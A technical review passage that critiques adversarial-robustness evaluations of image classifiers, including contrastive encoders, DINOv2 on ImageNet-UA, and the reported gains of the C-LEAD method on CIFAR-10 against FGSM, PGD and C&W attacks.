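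Dai and colleagues say that their bound can be loose and that they have not shown that an expansion function exists for neural networks in general. They measured several hundred saved networks and found that the variation on T stayed below a fixed multiple of the variation on S, but they tested only changes between ℓ∞ and ℓ2 budgets.

### What a contrastive encoder would need

Under this theory, a low contrastive loss does not guarantee low variation, because the loss averages over randomly drawn pairs, while variation depends on the two most distant versions of each input. A developer would have to search for those versions, as the adversarial contrastive methods partly do.

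The training alterations would also need an expansion function, which bounds a network's variation under the attack by its variation under those alterations. Ordinary augmentations may not have one. For example, averaging any network's outputs for an image and its mirror image gives a result that does not vary under horizontal flips, however much it varies under a pattern of pixel changes. Perfect alignment on flips therefore puts no limit on variation under a pixel attack.

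Dai and colleagues prove that expansion functions exist between norm budgets for linear encoders, but only if the encoder responds comparably to changes in every direction. Contrastive training aims to make an encoder ignore changes in some directions, so the theorem may not cover contrastively trained encoders.

The variation also depends on the size of the representations. Dividing every vector by ten and multiplying the classification layer's weights by ten leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but reduces the variation to a tenth. A fair comparison would measure variation on the logits, as Dai and colleagues did in their main experiments, or include σ.

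### Contrastive models on these suites

Jiang and colleagues tested the contrastive method ACL on an earlier version of Kang and colleagues' collection, and most of ACL's gain over another pre-training method carried over to these attacks. The collection's 2023 revision includes tests of CLIP and of the large self-supervised model DINOv2, which is in the same family as DINO, a model that trains without negatives.

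DINOv2 had the highest UA2 of the models tested, 27.7%, without adversarial training. It also kept 16.7% accuracy under PGD at 2/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. A fourfold increase in the budget should reduce accuracy far more, so the small drop is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Two attacks from AutoAttack then reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at every budget. The eight main attacks in ImageNet-UA also use PGD, so its UA2 may be too high as well.

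*Position* (2024) points out that ImageNet-UA, the 2023 suite of tests on ImageNet, uses only eight attacks at three strengths, and that researchers still know little about which other attacks a given defence will withstand. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) trains CIFAR-10 models on one attack and tests them on twelve, including those eight.

According to *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, orders ImageNet models by their accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Many of these models were trained on the same kind of attack, so a high rank is no evidence of how well they resist unseen ones. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) tested ranked models with a measure of change other than a plain norm, and one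 did better than expected from its rank. *PRBench* (2025) instead benchmarks probabilistic robustness, which concerns how often random changes cause errors.

### Reading C-LEAD's results

*C-LEAD*, published in October 2025, reports large gains from adversarial contrastive training. The method pairs each CIFAR-10 image with copies attacked by PGD and C&W, then freezes the encoder and trains a linear layer. FGSM is the unseen attack, not used in training. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the budget ε on a scale of 0 to 1.

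| Network | Attack | Before, ε = 0.03 | Before, ε = 0.06 | After, ε = 0.03 | After, ε = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | FGSM | 18.38 | 13.60 | 25.78 | 24.97 |
| ResNet-18 | PGD | 12.60 | 10.34 | 31.27 | 27.61 |
| ResNet-18 | C&W | 9.80 | 7.40 | 21.55 | 18.80 |
| ResNet-34 | FGSM | 19.70 | 16.52 | 53.23 | 49.16 |
| ResNet-34 | PGD | 14.29 | 11.40 | 61.01 | 58.60 |
| ResNet-34 | C&W | 17.62 | 12.95 | 58.66 | 51.79 |
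| ResNet-50 | FGSM | 18.47 | 14.32 | 55.28 | 50.86 |
| ResNet-50 | PGD | 15.59 | 11.60 | 68.67 | 57.56 |
| ResNet-50 | C&W | 16.40 | 13.26 | 59.85 | 52.20 |

FGSM is barely an unseen attack for a network trained on PGD, because it is the same as one PGD step that starts at the original image and uses the whole budget. Every image FGSM produces is therefore within the set that PGD searches, and a network that resisted that whole set would also resist FGSM. Mądry and colleagues ran a far more demanding test when they trained on FGSM and tested on PGD.

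A more serious problem is that PGD was the stronger attack on all three networks before training, but FGSM was stronger on all three afterwards. The trained ResNet-50 classified 68.67% of images correctly under PGD but only 55.28% under FGSM. If both attacks used the same images and budget, then for at least 13.39% of the images, FGSM fooled the network and PGD did not. The network's robust accuracy is then at most 55.28%, and a better attack might lower it further.

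One possible cause is gradient masking, in which case the encoder may have learned to resist only the particular way PGD searches for adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues warn against testing only with the attacks used in training because of this risk. The PGD test may also have been weak, since the undefended ResNet-50 kept 15.59% accuracy under it, whereas Kim and colleagues' undefended ResNet-50 kept 0.00% at almost the same budget. Both may have contributed. The paper gives neither the number of PGD steps nor a result under AutoAttack, which could help settle the question.

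The objection from Sabre's developers can't easily explain the gap. The paper's table lists 93.38% accuracy on unaltered images for the ResNet-50, so PGD could have accidentally corrected the classification of at most 6.62% of them. But the paper gives only one such figure per network, apparently from before the contrastive training. If the training lowered this accuracy substantially, PGD could have corrected more images, and the table would also leave out a drawback of the defence.

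The larger attack budget is 0.06 before training and 0.08 after, so those two columns are not directly comparable. Raising the budget from 0.03 to 0.08 lowered the trained ResNet-18's accuracy under FGSM by only 0.81 points, which is another of the warning signs.

The paper also compares its ResNet-50 with published results for other adversarially trained networks, some of them smaller. The ResNet-50 has the highest accuracy under PGD, an attack used in its training. Under FGSM, the only attack held out of training, it comes third of the four methods with a reported result.
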